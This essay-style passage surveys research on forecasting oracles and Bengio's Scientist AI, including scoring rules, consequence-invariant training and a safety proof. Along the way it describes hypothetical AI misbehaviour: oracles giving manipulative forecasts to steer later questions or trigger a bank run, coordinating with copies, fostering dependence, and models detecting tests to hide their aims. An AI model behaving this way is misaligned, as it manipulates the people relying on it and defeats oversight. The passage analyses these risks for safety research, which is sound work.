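An oracle designed to maximize its total score over many years could gain from a bad forecast now if it led people to ask easier questions later. For example, it might give up 0.05 on one answer to gain 0.01 on each of the next hundred. Rubi and Johannes point out that the incentive also depends on how the total is calculated. An oracle maximizing its number of correct answers would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimizing its number of wrong answers would do best if people stopped asking.

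Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend tying each of the low-bandwidth oracle's rewards to a single answer, which is meant to make the oracle care only about the current question. Rubi and Johannes call such an oracle myopic. It would have no reason to spend fifteen years making itself indispensable to an agriculture ministry, but it could still cause the bank run, because that would earn it a reward within a single question. Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every effect its answer might have.

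Myopia could also fail if many similar oracles were running. An oracle might reason that the others think as it does and will make the same choice. Without exchanging any messages, each oracle could then accept a slightly worse score on its own question to give answers that help the rest. Rubi and Johannes expect oracles that reason this way to be better at slow, subtle manipulation than those that consider only what their own answer causes.

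Ordinary training may not distinguish between these oracles. When an oracle learns from historical records, its forecasts cannot change what happened, so a consequence-blind oracle gets the same score as one that would cause a bank run if it could. Rubi and Johannes suggest that training may still favour honest reporting, because reporting a belief takes less calculation than working out which report would score best.

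### Honest forecasts that people can read

Other researchers try to keep forecasts honest without hiding any of them. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the rule has to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a machine trained on it might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of such forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

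Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when a question has three or more possible outcomes. Most questions a government would ask a superintelligence have at least three.

They also consider changing how the machine learns. After each forecast, the trainers treat the resulting chance of a run as fixed and move the next forecast towards it. In the bank example, a first forecast of 30 per cent produces a chance of about 25 per cent, so the next forecast is 25 per cent, and the series settles at 10. A first forecast of 70 per cent climbs to 90 instead. The machine ends up giving honest forecasts and never looks for the forecast that would score best. But its starting guess decides whether the bank is likely to fail, so it has great influence over the outcome without steering it.

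### Scientist AI

The most ambitious attempt to build an AI without goals is Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025. The paper that introduced it, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and opportunities to act. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals and few opportunities to act.

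The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. Today's chatbots learn to continue human writing and then to please the people who rate them, and Bengio thinks they pick up unintended goals from both stages. The predictor's training data separates established facts from things people have said. If the Flat Earth Society makes a claim about gravity, the data records only that the society made it. The predictor has to explain why the society would make that claim, and one possible explanation is that the society is mistaken.

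The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that what happens after the predictor gives an answer never affects its reward. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and tries to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of records gets no reward for influencing events in this way, because the events in the records have already happened.

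A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause any harm on the designers' list, and how likely those harms would be if it released nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working, but it also gives a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause a listed harm, so the program withholds it. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the program's choice among them still steers the outcome, but it follows written criteria that people can inspect and change. For the bank, it would presumably choose 10 per cent.

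*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper groups possible predictors by how well they satisfy the training objective, and considers what share of each group would be dangerous before any training. Let R be the largest of these shares, and C the most that training can multiply the share within a group. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

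Those two figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that all fit together, and only a tiny share of possible errors do. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern and could favour it only by accident.

The weak point is that a single fault can produce many errors that fit together, just as one wrong exchange rate makes every line of an invoice wrong in the same direction. If a predictor developed an internal rule that helped it explain the data but also made it underestimate a certain kind of harm, training could strengthen the rule because it improves accuracy. The theorem would still hold, since C is meant to cover accidents like this, but C might then be large.

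Experiments could help to settle this, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes some to test its assumptions. LawZero (2026) later announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* So the case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. LawZero's paper also states what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for it.

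### Whether a predictor is really not an agent

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting, since an AI that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the move it rates highest. Another commenter thought that acting on such a system's advice in any way turns it into an agent.

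A defender of the design replied that agents are a concern because they select outputs to bring about an outcome, even when people try to prevent it. An oracle selects its outputs for their truth, so if its readers respond differently, its answer stays the same and the outcome changes. This seems right, and the argument about oracles depends on this distinction between influence and control. But the defender explicitly set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where truth alone does not determine the answer.

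The first critic also pointed out that several theories might fit all the available data but disagree about things nobody has checked. A superintelligence could choose among them for its own reasons, and people might not notice that it had a choice. It would be in much the same position as the AI that used close calls to favour research programmes needing enormous computers.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises two objections. An honest predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. And a system that cannot run experiments may struggle to learn what causes what, so it would fall behind rivals that can. A reader replied that some causal knowledge is easy to get, for instance from the fact that causes generally precede effects. That helps, but some causal questions still require experiments, which is why drug companies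 run trials.

Bengio proposes to meet the demand for agents by building one from the predictor. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, reports his plan to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He believes the resulting agent can have the same kind of guarantees as the predictor, but the 2026 safety proof does not cover agents built on top of it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a related criticism of the wider proposal. It says that the argument against hidden goals applies to the predictor by itself, and that whether anyone builds an agent from it is a matter of governance. Companies that already sell agents have an obvious reason to do so.

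### What a reward does not settle

The counterfactual oracle, the single-question reward and Scientist AI all specify what training rewards, but this does not determine what the trained machine will pursue. Training adjusts a network until its answers score well, and networks with different aims could give the same answers, just as a student who loves chemistry and one who only wants to please her father can hand in identical exam papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes one form of this problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI's goal leads it to behave as intended throughout training and testing but differently later.

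Armstrong and O'Rourke's mathematics describes a machine whose goal is the reward R, but training might instead produce one whose goal is to make people depend on it. This is a serious gap in the case for the counterfactual oracle. Earning nothing for the answers people read would not discourage such a machine from using them to create dependence, because reward was never its goal. It would also have good reason to answer the hidden questions accurately, so that its developers kept it in use, and its training record would therefore look perfect.

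Developers can test a model to learn its aims, but the tests are becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Researchers at LawZero also found that language models could detect and locate deliberate disturbances to their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, the researchers discuss whether a model could tell that it is in training. The experiment does not show that any model uses such a signal to hide an aim. Still, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a model's aims if the model may know it is being tested.

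Bengio and colleagues try to narrow the gap by having the system put its reasons into ordinary sentences, assign a probability to each, and use those probabilities to reach its answer. People should then be able to inspect any plan the system could put into words. The researchers concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because the network might hold beliefs that never become sentences. They also intend to train the predictor from scratch. Adapting an existing chatbot would be quicker, but 80,000 Hours notes that it would lose the mathematical guarantees.

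Some kinds of training are riskier than others, even given the gap between reward and aims. The defender in the online discussion compared a system that learns over several years to raise a company's share price with one that learns only to match fixed records. The first is much more likely to become an agent that pushes the world towards an outcome, because its training selects for that. The fourth premise would therefore be less likely to hold for a machine like Bengio's predictor, though nobody could yet rule it out by examining the machine.

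### Honest answers to the wrong people

Even if a predictor has no aims, its owner can use it to pursue his own. The owner of the newspaper's AI could ask which forecast would make the most people withdraw their money, and an honest predictor would give him the answer. The program that withholds harmful answers helps only if he leaves it on and has not edited its list of harms. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks people are more likely to use AI to concentrate power than to lose control of it by accident, partly because he sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control.

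Honesty also wouldn't stop the unplanned dependence that left the country's breeding courses without students, because somebody at the agriculture ministry would have to think of asking about it. If the ministry asked in the first year whether farmers could still return to the old wheat after fifteen years, an honest predictor would give the true odds, while an oracle that wanted to be needed might avoid doing so.
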